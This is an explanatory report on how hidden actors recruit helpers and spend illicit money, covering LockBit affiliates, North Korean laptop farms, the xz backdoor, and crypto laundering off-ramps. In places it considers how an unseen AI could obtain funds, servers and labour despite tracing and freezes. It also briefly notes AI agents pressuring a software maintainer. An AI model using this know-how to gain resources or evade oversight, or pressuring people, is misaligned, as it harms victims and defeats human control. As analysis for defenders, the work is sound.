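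The National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos* describes how the police left LockBit's own leak site running for several days and used it to publish what they had learned about the group, including a list of its affiliates. The police could publicize many promises that LockBit had broken. After an affiliate attacked a children's hospital in December 2022, LockBitSupp apologized, supplied a free decryptor and said he had expelled the affiliate. In fact the affiliate stayed, built another 127 attacks and collected several ransoms.

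On 7 May 2024 the authorities named LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a 31-year-old from the Russian city of Voronezh. The UK, the US and Australia imposed sanctions on him, and the US offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest. Because of the sanctions, a company that pays him a ransom may be breaking the law. The US indictment alleges that after the February raid he offered the police his services in exchange for the identities of his competitors.

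The National Crime Agency reported in May that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and monthly LockBit attacks in the UK by 73 per cent. The agency was assessing its own operation, and Trend Micro's evidence suggests that LockBit was already in decline. Still, such a steep fall within three months is hard to explain by slow replies and a bad leak site. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026) attributes the damage to affiliates' loss of confidence as well as to the seizures. "Dismantled" overstates the result, because Khoroshev remained at large and LockBit kept recruiting.

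### What the affiliates earned

Exactly a year after the authorities named Khoroshev, somebody broke into the lite panel, left the message "Don't do crime CRIME IS BAD xoxo from Prague" and published its database. The records cover 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. LockBitSupp admitted the breach but said that his full panel was unaffected. He had boasted on a forum that he had enough savings to work without profit for the rest of his life, and that he would carry on as long as he had one affiliate left.

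Trellix found 18 ransom payments in the database, worth about $2.34 million at $92,000 per bitcoin. Vojtáš counted 19 payments worth $2.66 million, a higher total mainly because he used a later and higher exchange rate. He also found 40 active affiliates. Trellix's total works out to an average of about $58,000 in ransoms for each of them, or $47,000 after LockBit's commission.

Almost no affiliate earned that much. One victim of an affiliate called "Swan" paid about 21 bitcoins, or $1.94 million at Trellix's rate. Without that payment, the average falls to roughly $10,000 in ransoms, of which an affiliate would keep less than $8,000. Only ten of the 40 active affiliates received anything, so the typical one earned nothing. "Christopher" collected ransoms most often. More than half of his 14 victims paid, but none paid more than about $60,000. "JamesCraig" attacked 11 victims and received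 one ransom of $1,500.

Even in LockBit's best years, affiliates often earned nothing. Of the 194 whom the National Crime Agency identified, up to 114 appear never to have received a ransom, although they had paid to join. A few large payments, advertised with pictures of sports cars, were evidently enough to keep people trying. Because LockBit paid affiliates only commission, it lost nothing when one failed and could afford to recruit many who would.

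Gray and colleagues used the leaked database to measure how far LockBit had fallen. They compared the organizations in it with those named on LockBit's leak site, looked up the victims' web domains to remove test entries, and matched payment addresses from the chats to transfers on Bitcoin's ledger. They counted 156 targets that affiliates had successfully attacked and 18 that paid, a rate of 11.5 per cent. Because so few paid, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 18 per cent. The rate also depends on which victims are counted. It is 22 per cent among the 81 victims known to have negotiated over a ransom, and 7 per cent across the 246 victim records in the database.

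The study sets the 11.5 per cent beside a rate of 54 per cent for LockBit 3.0, the version in use before Operation Cronos, and concludes that the group's success rate fell by a factor of 4.7. The comparison seems to rest on a mistake. The 54 per cent is 80 divided by 148, and in the National Crime Agency's figures those are numbers of affiliates. It identified 148 affiliates who built attacks, and 80 of them appear to have received at least one ransom. They cannot be numbers of attacks or victims, because the agency counted more than 7,000 attacks and at least 2,110 victims who entered negotiations. The leaked database allows a comparison of affiliates with affiliates:

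| | LockBit up to February 2024 (National Crime Agency) | Lite panel, December 2024 to April 2025 (Gray and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Registered affiliates | 194 | 75 |
| Built an attack | 148 | 54 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| Received a ransom | 80 | 10 |
| Paid, as a share of those who built an attack | 54% | 19% |

On this measure, the success rate fell by a factor of about three. Some of that fall comes from the later records being shorter, since many of the earlier affiliates had a year or two to obtain a ransom and those on the lite panel had four months at most. The lite panel was also open to beginners, and any established affiliates on the full panel are missing from the data.

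LockBit's income shows the decline more clearly. If the indictment is right about the $500 million, the group and its affiliates took around $10 million a month between early 2020 and February 2024. The lite panel brought in a little over $500,000 a month, most of it from one victim. Gray and colleagues also traced LockBit's known Bitcoin addresses over the group's whole history, assuming that addresses that spent money together in one transaction had the same owner. They found that payments fell steeply after Operation Cronos and credit the police. That is probably partly right, but victims of every ransomware group were becoming less willing to pay.

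### Ransomware and LockBit 5.0 in 2026

Ransomware payments peaked at $1.25 billion in 2023, according to figures from the tracing firm Chainalysis reported in *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024* (Freed, 2025). The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives the firm's later totals as $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, so payments may not have fallen between those two years. Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026) reports that TRM Labs, another tracing firm, estimated about $850 million for 2025.

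Ransomware gangs now have to attack many more victims to earn their money. Chainalysis found that the number of claimed attacks rose by half in 2025. The share of victims who paid fell from 63 per cent to 29 per cent in a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*; The Record gives 28 per cent for 2025. Companies have become better at recovering without paying, and many have learned that criminals often break promises to delete stolen data. By late 2026 fewer than one incident in four ended in payment, according to the negotiating firm Coveware, though the average payment was still just over $1 million.

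Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports figures from the security company Check Point for the third quarter of the year. Ransomware groups listed 2,830 victims on their leak sites, the most in any quarter. The number of groups with at least one victim rose from 91 to 117 in three months, and the ten largest accounted for 49 per cent of victims, down from 71 per cent at the start of the year.

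LockBit, which has relaunched as LockBit 5.0, was no longer among those ten. It had listed fewer victims in each quarter of 2026. ITPro's *5 RaaS groups that should be on businesses’ radars* ranks it roughly fourth, but over a whole year. LockBit's activity has also been uneven. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) counted 26 and 33 new victims in two consecutive weeks of June, then between four and ten a week from early August. RansomLook's *Lockbit5*, a public tracker, had 336 listings for the new version by 22 August, including 18 from the previous 30 days. These listings are a poor guide to LockBit's income because the gang writes them itself and has padded them before, and a victim who pays quickly may never appear.

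Researchers cited by Help Net Security suggest that the affiliates who left for other services after Operation Cronos already had new partners when LockBit relaunched, and saw no reason to return. LockBit lost much of its power when its affiliates stopped cooperating, as La Boétie would have predicted. But most of them had never been loyal to LockBitSupp. Any operator with working software and a believable promise to pay could hire them. In the third quarter of 2026, victims appeared under the names of 42 groups that Check Point had never seen before.

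## North Korean remote workers and the "Jia Tan" persona

LockBit's affiliates knew they were dealing with a criminal who hid his name, but people who meet an invented identity at work usually believe it is real. They may give it a position with wages, equipment or access that they would not give an anonymous stranger. Thousands of North Koreans have got jobs at foreign companies using invented identities. An unknown person or group using the name "Jia Tan" volunteered to work on xz, a program that many internet servers rely on, and gained control of it.

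### What a remote job needs from people on the spot

North Korea trains programmers at elite technical schools and has them work remotely for foreign companies, often while living in China or Russia. US sanctions forbid almost all business with North Korea, so the programmers apply for jobs under false identities. Their government takes an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of what they earn, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026).

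North Korean remote workers first need an identity that will pass an employer's checks. Some people lend theirs for a fee, and others don't know that a worker is using theirs. Victims have ended up with tax debts on wages they never earned, and one could not get unemployment benefits because a worker was using their Social Security number.

The employer then posts a laptop to its new employee, so somebody at an American address has to receive it and keep it running while the programmer operates it from abroad. Investigators call a home that holds many of these machines a "laptop farm". Somebody with a bank account also has to accept the wages and pass them on. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments issued jointly, describes these methods and notes that the account holder keeps part of the money as a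 fee.

### Christina Chapman

Christina Chapman, of Litchfield Park, Arizona, did nearly all of these jobs. According to the indictment against her, a stranger contacted her on LinkedIn in March 2020 and asked her to be the American face of a company. The US Department of Justice dates the conspiracy from October 2020 to October 2023. In that time, she helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 US companies, including a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and one of the five largest television networks (IRS, *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme*, 2025). The workers used 68 stolen identities and earned about $17.1 million.

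Chapman labelled each laptop with the company that owned it and the identity that went with it. She sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million* (Gerut, 2025) reports that at one point she had so much to do that she hired two assistants. Federal agents found more than 90 laptops when they searched her house in October 2023.

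She charged $176,850 for all this over three years, or about $59,000 a year. That is 1 per cent of what the workers earned, and about $570 for each company she helped to deceive. The workers had to trust her with far more money than that, because many of their wages went into her own bank accounts. The court later made her forfeit $284,555.92 that was due to the North Koreans, which is more than her total fees. As with LockBit's affiliates, the prospect of further income probably kept her from cheating them.

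Chapman told the FBI she had no idea North Korea was involved. That may be true, but she can't have thought the work was legal. She forged payroll cheques in the names of people whose identities the workers had stolen, and she deleted about ten Skype conversations when she learned agents were raiding her house. She pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison.

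### What the helpers earned

Kejia Wang, a manager in New Jersey, knew more than Chapman says she did. He travelled to China in 2023 to meet his contacts, one of whom he knew to be North Korean, and later supervised at least five Americans who kept laptops at home. Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026) describes how he and one of the five, Zhenxing Wang, also set up companies with no staff or business so that the workers would seem to be affiliated with a legitimate American firm. Help Net Security's *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track* (2026) covers Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince, who ran smaller operations.

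| Helpers | Workers' earnings | Helpers' income | Share | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | $17.1 million | $176,850 | 1% | 102 months |
| Kejia Wang, Zhenxing Wang and others | over $5 million | nearly $700,000 | about 14% | 108 and 92 months |
| Erick Prince | over $943,000 | $89,000 | about 9% | 18 months |
| Matthew Knoot | over $250,000 | $15,100 (the sum he forfeited) | about 6% | 18 months |

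These shares are far below the 80 per cent kept by LockBit's affiliates, whose work took skill. Almost anyone with a spare room can look after a laptop, so the North Koreans can pay much less. The FBI has seen them discuss where to find Americans "facing financial stress", as Greig (2026) reports in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*. The North Koreans often claim to be Chinese people who need a temporary American presence, or Eastern Europeans who have fled the war in Ukraine.

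Some workers use threats when fees and cover stories fail. The FBI said in a public notice, reported by Greig, that North Koreans had hired Americans to go to the homes of laptop hosts and intimidate them. Someone on another continent can therefore put physical pressure on a helper, but only by finding a second helper willing to do it.

### How large the scheme is

In September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and other devices. In October prosecutors announced the arrest of two Americans accused of helping North Korean workers earn at least $3 million from more than 70 companies. Vicens reports in *DOJ arrests two, seizes 187 devices in North Korean laptop farm crackdown* that the case involves the identities of 25 Americans.

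The Chapman, Wang, Prince and Knoot cases and the October indictment together come to about $26 million over several years, but estimates of the total are much larger. The United Nations has put it at up to $600 million a year, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) cites an estimate of $800 million. Either most of the scheme remains hidden or the estimates are too high. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that the US Treasury sanctioned six workers who had earned at least $750,000 since 2025. That is nearly $70,000 a year each, and at that rate earning $800 million would take more than 11,000 workers. But the Treasury's figure is a minimum, and some workers hold several jobs at once.

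Even the higher estimate is not all profit for the regime, which also steals cryptocurrency, sometimes more than $100 million at a time.

### Artificial faces and hired ones

The workers were early users of AI for deception. Gerut reports that they use it to manage a dozen or more identities at once, and language models let them write convincing profiles in a second language. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* describes voice-changing software that disguises accents in interviews and a face-swapping app that puts a worker's face into a stolen identity document. Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) reports that the FBI has also warned of face-swapping during live video interviews.

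The FBI reported in October 2026 that, despite these tools, the North Koreans were paying Americans to stand in for them in a growing range of ways, including appearing on camera, attending interviews, and giving fingerprints or urine samples. Employers had presumably become more suspicious of video, and some of their checks must be done in person. The workers had also tried to get jobs at two federal agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and the Federal Protective Service, but WYSU (2025) reports that they failed.

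Some North Korean workers, once hired, now pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do the job. In these cases, the North Koreans contribute the false identity and the network of helpers that supports it. An FBI official said after Chapman's sentencing that North Korea "can't succeed without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens". He had a reason to stress the importance of American helpers, because he wanted to deter others, but the workers' spending on helpers supports his claim.

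### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Jia Tan, who needed no laptop farm, targeted xz, a file-compression program that Lasse Collin maintained as an unpaid hobby. Several popular versions of the Linux operating system loaded part of xz into OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to remote servers. Anyone who could secretly alter xz might be able to get into those servers.

*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, follows Jia Tan from a first, harmless contribution on 29 October 2021. More useful corrections followed, and Collin began to accept them. In April 2022 someone called "Jigar Kumar" complained on the project's mailing list that Jia Tan's changes were taking too long to be accepted, although Collin had already accepted four of them. In May a "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologized for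 his slowness and said that Jia Tan might have a bigger role in future.

The messages became harsher in June. Kumar wrote that the maintainer had lost interest or no longer cared. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and reminded the list that he was unpaid. Ens said he was sorry to hear it, then suggested that Collin give up part of the project. By the end of the month, Collin called Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

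Cox thinks that Kumar and Ens were probably invented. He cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who noticed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in stolen databases. If so, the attacker posed as both the helpful colleague and the impatient users. It is less clear how much the pressure achieved, because Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the worst of the emails arrived, and an exhausted maintainer with one reliable volunteer might well have promoted that volunteer anyway. AI agents have since pressured a software maintainer too.

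By 30 December 2022, fourteen months after the first contribution, Jia Tan could change the code directly and, according to The Intercept (2024), no longer needed anyone's approval. Jia Tan published a new version of xz the following March and arranged for Google's automated testing service to send its bug reports to Jia Tan. Satoshi had also won over strangers with good code, but unlike Satoshi's helpers, Collin had to give Jia Tan access. He could judge from two years of good work that Jia Tan was competent and patient, but not what Jia Tan would do with the access.

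### Five weeks in 2024

On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added the backdoor, hidden in the project's test files, which few people would examine. It would have let the attacker run commands on an affected server without logging in. The release containing it came out the next day, and Jia Tan began trying to persuade Linux distributors to adopt it. According to *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (Boehs, 2024), a Fedora contributor recalled hearing about its "great new features". "Hans Jansen", another name with no history elsewhere, asked Debian to take the updated version.

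The attacker was soon in a hurry. A memory-checking tool began to report errors in the new release, and Jia Tan replaced the hidden files, giving a false reason for the change. Meanwhile, other developers removed unneeded connections between Linux programs, including the one the backdoor relied on. The backdoor would have stopped working once distributors adopted that change.

Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident while investigating a delay of about 500 milliseconds, according to bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor*. He warned distributors privately on 28 March and the public a day later. Debian immediately went back to an older version. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, less than five weeks after Jia Tan planted it and 29 months after Jia Tan's first contribution. It might have lasted much longer if it had run faster,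 since nobody who dealt with Jia Tan is known to have raised the alarm.

### Helpers who knew and helpers who did not

The threat of prison could not have deterred Collin, because he did not know he was helping an attacker. Getting his help took the attacker only time, but it ended as soon as he learned the truth. He began removing Jia Tan's changes, even though GitHub, which hosted the project, had suspended his account along with Jia Tan's. The workers had to pay Chapman for her help. The law could punish her for it, but she carried on for three years with work she must have known was fraudulent, and stopped only when the FBI arrived.

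The North Koreans needed both helpers who were deceived and helpers who knew they were breaking the law. Employers supplied the $17.1 million and the laptops because they believed they had hired Americans, and Chapman's job was to maintain that belief. A small payment to her could bring in so much because a few knowing helpers could deceive hundreds of companies.

Jia Tan did not need someone like Chapman because a volunteer project does not send its contributors laptops, pay them wages or check their passports. The role brought in no income, so whoever was behind the name needed another way to support more than two years of work.

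## Turning stolen cryptocurrency into spending power

North Korea's remote workers were paid in dollars, so they needed people like Christina Chapman to receive the money in their own bank accounts. A thief who steals cryptocurrency does not need a bank until he wants to buy something from a seller who will not accept cryptocurrency. How much the stolen funds are worth to him depends on how much he can exchange before somebody freezes them or identifies him.

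### Why coins are easier to hold than to spend

One person can store the private key to a billion dollars in cryptocurrency on a memory stick, but anyone can read the ledger that records every transfer. The ledger lists addresses rather than names, so tracing firms such as Chainalysis, Elliptic and TRM Labs label the addresses that received stolen coins and follow the coins from there. Splitting the coins among thousands of addresses slows the tracing but often doesn't stop it, because software can follow that many.

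Besides checking identities, large exchanges screen deposits for coins linked to thefts. A thief who deposits such coins puts them where the authorities can seize them. In *United States of America v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the forfeiture of 145 accounts containing funds linked to alleged North Korean thefts from exchanges. Owners who are afraid to give their names can hardly defend such a case, and the government won by default judgment, which a court can grant when nobody defends it.

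Stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a value of $1, are even easier to stop. The issuer controls the program that records who owns the tokens, and can block an address so that tokens held there can't be moved. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, most of it in about twenty minutes. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026), citing TRM Labs, reports that the issuer Tether froze $971 million of its tokens 37 minutes after the main theft, and another issuer, Circle, froze $823 million three minutes later. The hackers still had more than 420,000 ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, and 18,270 bitcoins, together worth about $2.4 billion. These couldn't be frozen in the same way because neither currency has an issuer.

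A thief loses the use of stolen tokens as soon as the issuer blocks the address holding them, but returning the tokens to their owner takes longer. BitGo, which issues a stablecoin called USD1, moved $27.8 million of it from the hackers' wallet to Binance without their consent, as Jeong reports in *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*. Circle cannot move its frozen tokens this way, according to a German market report, *Binance* (2026). It has instead agreed to issue new tokens to the US authorities if a court approves the forfeiture of $1.1 billion, according to Gulf News' *US moves to recover $1.1 billion stolen in Binance hack*.

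### The off-ramps that official documents describe

Exchanges have the most buyers, so thieves try to use them under other names. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, published a report on the country's online income, *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). The report alleges that Chinese nationals gave North Korean operatives forged identity papers and access to payment systems, according to IBTimes UK's *North Korea Accused of Stealing $2.84 Billion in Crypto Since 2024*.

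Private brokers, also called over-the-counter traders, buy coins directly from the holder, and some ask few questions. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged Sim Hyon Sop, a North Korean banker, with conspiring with such traders to use stolen funds to buy goods for North Korea. Such an arrangement would let someone with stolen coins get goods without holding dollars.

Money mules receive money in their own bank accounts and pass it on, as Chapman did with the workers' wages. Some know they are moving money for criminals, while others believe they have found a job processing payments.

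Gift cards are a minor route compared with brokers, who handle much larger sums. In 2020 the US Treasury said that Tian Yinyin, a Chinese national, had exchanged nearly $1.4 million in bitcoin for Apple iTunes gift cards while laundering money for North Korean hackers.

Exchanges, brokers, mules and card sellers generally have legal names and bank accounts, so investigators can often find them even when they can't find the thief. Anyone who knowingly takes that risk will want a share of the money. A thief can avoid these intermediaries only by buying from merchants who accept cryptocurrency directly.

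### Bitfinex: a fifth of the coins in five years

Ilya Lichtenstein, a technology entrepreneur in New York, broke into the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 and approved more than 2,000 transfers to a wallet he controlled. He took 119,754 bitcoins, then worth $71 million (Singh, 2024, *US man sentenced to 5 years over laundering crypto stolen from Bitfinex*). When agents arrested him and his wife, Heather Morgan, in February 2022, that many bitcoins were worth about $4.5 billion.

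By then about 25,000 of the bitcoins had left the wallet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement on the day of the arrests. That is 21 per cent of the haul in more than five years, and an upper limit on what the couple spent, because only some of that money reached accounts they controlled. The announcement gives no total for their spending. The value of the coins they moved depends on when they sold them, since 25,000 bitcoins were worth about $15 million at the price on the day of the theft and about $940 million at the price on the day of the arrests.

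Lichtenstein put a lot of work into moving that fifth. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bitfinex Hacker Sentenced in Money Laundering Conspiracy Involving Billions in Stolen Cryptocurrency* describes how he used accounts in fictitious names, exchanged bitcoin for other cryptocurrencies, and deposited funds at darknet markets, which are illegal online marketplaces. He also used mixing services, which pool many people's coins to obscure where each came from. The couple used US business accounts to make their banking look legitimate and exchanged some of the money for gold coins.

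Agents still took the other 95,000 bitcoins, because they searched Lichtenstein's online accounts and found the private keys in his files. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering, and in November 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. The coins he had not laundered had meanwhile risen in value from about $56 million to about $3.6 billion, so holding them had added far more to his wealth, on paper, than his laundering could have.

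### James Zhong: nine years of holding

James Zhong, of Georgia, USA, kept almost all the bitcoin he stole. In September 2012 he exploited a fault in the withdrawal system of Silk Road, a darknet market best known for drugs, and took about 50,000 bitcoins, then worth around $12 each, or about $600,000 in total. In November 2021 agents seized 50,676 bitcoins from devices hidden in his home, according to the IRS's *Historic $3.36 billion cryptocurrency seizure and conviction in connection with Silk Road* (2022).

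The coins were worth $3.36 billion when the agents found them and $1.04 billion a year later, according to CoinDesk (2022). The agents also found $661,900 in cash, which is more than all the stolen coins were worth in 2012, although the cash may not have come from them.

Zhong may have been unable to spend the money during those nine years, or he may have chosen to wait. Waiting made sense if he was in no hurry, since people who bought bitcoin legally in 2012 and never sold it also did extraordinarily well. Satoshi's silence is ambiguous in the same way. Waiting is risky for a thief, though, because the evidence stays on the ledger while the methods for reading it improve. The IRS's *Silk Road dark web fraud defendant sentenced following seizure and forfeiture* (2023) reports that Zhong pleaded guilty to wire fraud and that a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

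### Bybit: a billion dollars in eleven days

The hackers who robbed the exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 worked much faster. US authorities have linked them to Lazarus Group, which works for the North Korean state. Gulf News' *Bybit sues North Korea and Lazarus Group over $1.5 billion crypto hack* describes how they broke into one of Bybit's suppliers and altered the address for a transfer, so that Bybit sent them about 401,000 ether, worth $1.5 billion. On 4 March, eleven days after the theft, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said they had already exchanged 83 per cent of the haul, or over $1 billion worth, for bitcoin.

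The amount the thieves finally received in ordinary money is harder to establish. Bybit (2026) announced in August, nearly eighteen months after the theft, that it had recovered about $48.4 million and that exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million. Together these sums are about 5 per cent of the haul, leaving $1.42 billion. An editorial from VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, claims that North Korea has converted all of the stolen cryptocurrency into ordinary money. DL News reports that investigators have tied a much smaller sum, over $100 million, to a partner in Hong Kong who helped convert it.

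The American claim and Bybit's figures could both be true, although they seem to conflict. If the North Koreans sold the coins to brokers before anyone seized them, the sale could have paid for missiles, and the brokers would have taken the loss when Bybit recovered the coins. The US government has a reason to stress the danger, and it may also know things it has not published. Most of the haul probably reached brokers, because so little of it has been found, but the public evidence does not prove this.

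### What a state has that a lone thief lacks

Stealing the coins may take very few people. North Korea has thousands of hackers, but its best unit, TraderTraitor, may have only about a dozen members, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea’s hackers supercharge crypto heists with AI skills*. The FBI blames that unit for the Binance theft, though North Korea denies involvement.

Spending the stolen coins takes many more people. The hackers pass the money to Chinese organized crime groups that specialize in laundering, according to Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX in The Straits Times' *North Korean hackers linked to crypto thefts among world’s best, experts say*. North Korea also has helpers in Russia, Argentina, Cambodia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, according to the VOA editorial.

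These helpers have a reason to pay North Korea what they owe it, much as LockBit's affiliates had a reason to send the operator his 20 per cent. Barnhart puts North Korea's total cryptocurrency thefts at roughly $13.5 billion, so a broker who stole one consignment would lose a very valuable customer. Lichtenstein and Zhong each had only one haul to sell, so they could not offer a broker repeat business.

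Hackers in North Korea, unlike the two Americans, also live beyond the reach of the police, so their helpers abroad run the greatest risk of arrest. The U.S. Department of the Treasury has sanctioned eight people and two organizations that it accuses of laundering North Korean funds. German police closed eXch, an exchange that launderers allegedly used after the Bybit theft. A state that loses some of its brokers can use others, but a lone thief who loses his only broker has to find a new one he doesn't know.

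However, a state cannot stop an issuer from freezing its tokens. By late November 2026, issuers had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent, of the funds stolen from Binance. This share was much larger than in the Bybit case, mainly because the hackers took many stablecoins from Binance, while Bybit lost ether.

The Straits Times' *North Korean launderers turn to little-known crypto services to move Binance haul* traces the rest of the money. More than $600 million had passed through THORChain, a network that swaps one cryptocurrency for another without checking identities, though that estimate may count some coins twice. Another $342 million had passed through a mixing service. THORChain may have earned up to $1 million in fees, less than 0.2 per cent of what passed through it, so swapping coins for other coins is cheap. But Elliptic says that to get cash, the launderers will still need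 a broker or something similar. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs expects the laundering to take months or even years, but points out that North Korea would profit greatly from even a fraction of the haul.

### What selling Satoshi's coins would involve

Satoshi appears to have earned his coins by mining, so an exchange that knew who he was could lawfully handle them. He would find it hard to stay hidden while selling so many. 1.1 million bitcoins would be worth $65.45 billion at the early December 2026 price of $59,500 each.

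Estimates of how much bitcoin people trade in a day vary widely, partly because some exchanges exaggerate, so assume a round $10 billion. Satoshi's hoard would then equal six and a half days of all the world's trading. To avoid pushing the price down, he might limit himself to a small share *s* of the daily volume *V*. The sale would take

days = (coins × price) / (*s* × *V*)

Selling 1 per cent of the volume would mean selling $100 million a day, or about 1,680 coins, and he would finish in 655 days if the price held. At 5 per cent he would need 131 days. If the true volume is $20 billion, both times would halve.

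Sellers willing to identify themselves have sold large amounts of bitcoin. The US government sold 144,336 bitcoins from the laptop of Silk Road's founder for $48.2 million, or about $334 each, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Forfeiture Of $48 Million*. More recently, Binance took about a week to replace 7,500 bitcoins in its protection fund, worth some $450 million, with a stablecoin, as Financial Watch's *Binance CEO Teng Apologises for $6.3 Billion October Hack* (2026) reports. At that pace, selling Satoshi's bitcoins would take almost three years, so the quantity makes a sale difficult, but a patient seller could probably complete it.

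He could not sell the coins unnoticed. Sergio Lerner has published the patterns that mark the early miner's blocks, and anyone can use a program to watch them. At 50 coins a block, selling 1,680 coins a day would mean emptying about 34 blocks daily. Emptying even one would attract attention, since almost none of these coins have ever moved. Traders would soon learn that the keys had survived. They could not tell whether the owner meant to sell 50 coins or all 1.1 million, which is more than 5 per cent of the bitcoins that will ever exist, and many would try to sell before he did.

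Buyers might also become scarce just when he needed them. The Block's *Binance* reports that orders within 0.2 per cent of the market price on the exchange's main bitcoin futures market normally total about $113 million, or some 1,900 coins. They fell to $71 million in the hours after the October theft, then recovered within days. Futures are contracts on the price, not sales of coins, so the figures are only a rough guide. But they show how quickly traders withdraw orders after alarming news.

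Satoshi could sell just the 50 coins from a single block for about $3 million, enough to hire many people. But even that small sale would publicly reveal that someone had the keys, and a large exchange would still ask for his name.

### Purchases that need no off-ramp

An actor that wants servers or labour may not need dollars, because some companies rent out computers or sell online services for cryptocurrency, and some workers, including people who take jobs from AI agents, accept stablecoins. Binance's payment service and cards let customers spend coins more widely. Financial Watch reports that the service has 2.7 million monthly users and that Binance has issued more than 1.4 million payment cards in 38 countries. Binance checks its customers' identities, though, so a hidden actor would have to borrow or forge one.

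A seller who accepts coins has to deal with exchanging them. Freelancers need ordinary money for expenses such as rent, and most will exchange their coins through an account in their own name. If the exchange finds that the coins were stolen, it may freeze the account, even if the freelancer only designed a logo. Coins that a donor gave openly, like the bitcoin Marc Andreessen sent to Truth Terminal, don't cause this problem. Tracing and freezing therefore hamper an AI far more if it steals money than if it earns it or receives it as gifts.

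As of 2026, US sanctions forbid Americans to deal with a listed person whether payment is in dollars or cryptocurrency, so a company that rents a server to one can be liable even if no bank was involved. Since the end of 2024, the European Union has required cryptocurrency companies to send the names of the payer and recipient with each transfer. This rule does not cover payments between private wallets that involve no such company.

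The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. It takes effect on 18 January 2027, and the German report *Binance* notes that the Federal Reserve is struggling to finish its rules in time. Tether and Circle already freeze tokens. But anyone can receive stablecoins in a private wallet without giving a name, and the issuer has no reason to block the address until someone connects it with a crime.

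## Murder-for-hire websites and violence ordered online

For about ten years, websites have offered murders for bitcoin, which lets customers pay without revealing their names. Some customers have sent these sites tens of thousands of dollars, but nobody has traced a killing to a hitman supplied by one of them. Criminal networks and Russian intelligence services, however, have recruited strangers online who went on to shoot at people and burn down buildings.

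### How Besa Mafia took its customers' money

Besa Mafia, the best documented of these sites, was taking orders by early 2016. It was on the dark web, which people can reach only with software that hides their location. Its owner called himself Yura and claimed to work for Albanian gangsters. The site looked like a dark web drug market, with user accounts, private messages and an escrow service.

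Chris Monteiro, a London cybersecurity professional who debunked dark web legends in his spare time, described Yura's routine to Jack Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*. When a customer asked whether Yura had a hitman nearby, Yura always said that he did and that the job would take a week. The customer sent the target's name and address, agreed a price, usually $5,000 or $10,000, and paid it into escrow. Yura then made excuses, and the customer had to pay more. He would say that the hitman had gone to the house and failed, or that the job was harder than it looked and needed a more expensive hitman. The Express Tribune's *Besa Mafia* adds another excuse, that the police had arrested the hitman.

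Yura told customers who feared being cheated that escrow would stop a hitman from taking their money without carrying out the killing. But Yura held the escrow himself and owned the supposedly independent escrow services he recommended.

A hacker copied the site's messages in the spring of 2016 and put them online. Ormsby's *The Little Texas Hit that Wasn’t* includes some of them, among them an exchange between Yura and a Texan who wanted his wife dead. The man said a divorce court had frozen his money and offered to pay double afterwards. Yura refused, but lowered his demand from $5,000 to a deposit of $500. The Texan grew suspicious, reasoning that real gangsters would not worry about being paid late because no customer would dare to cheat them. This was a good argument, since Yura's insistence on money in advance suggested that he had no way to punish customers who didn't pay.

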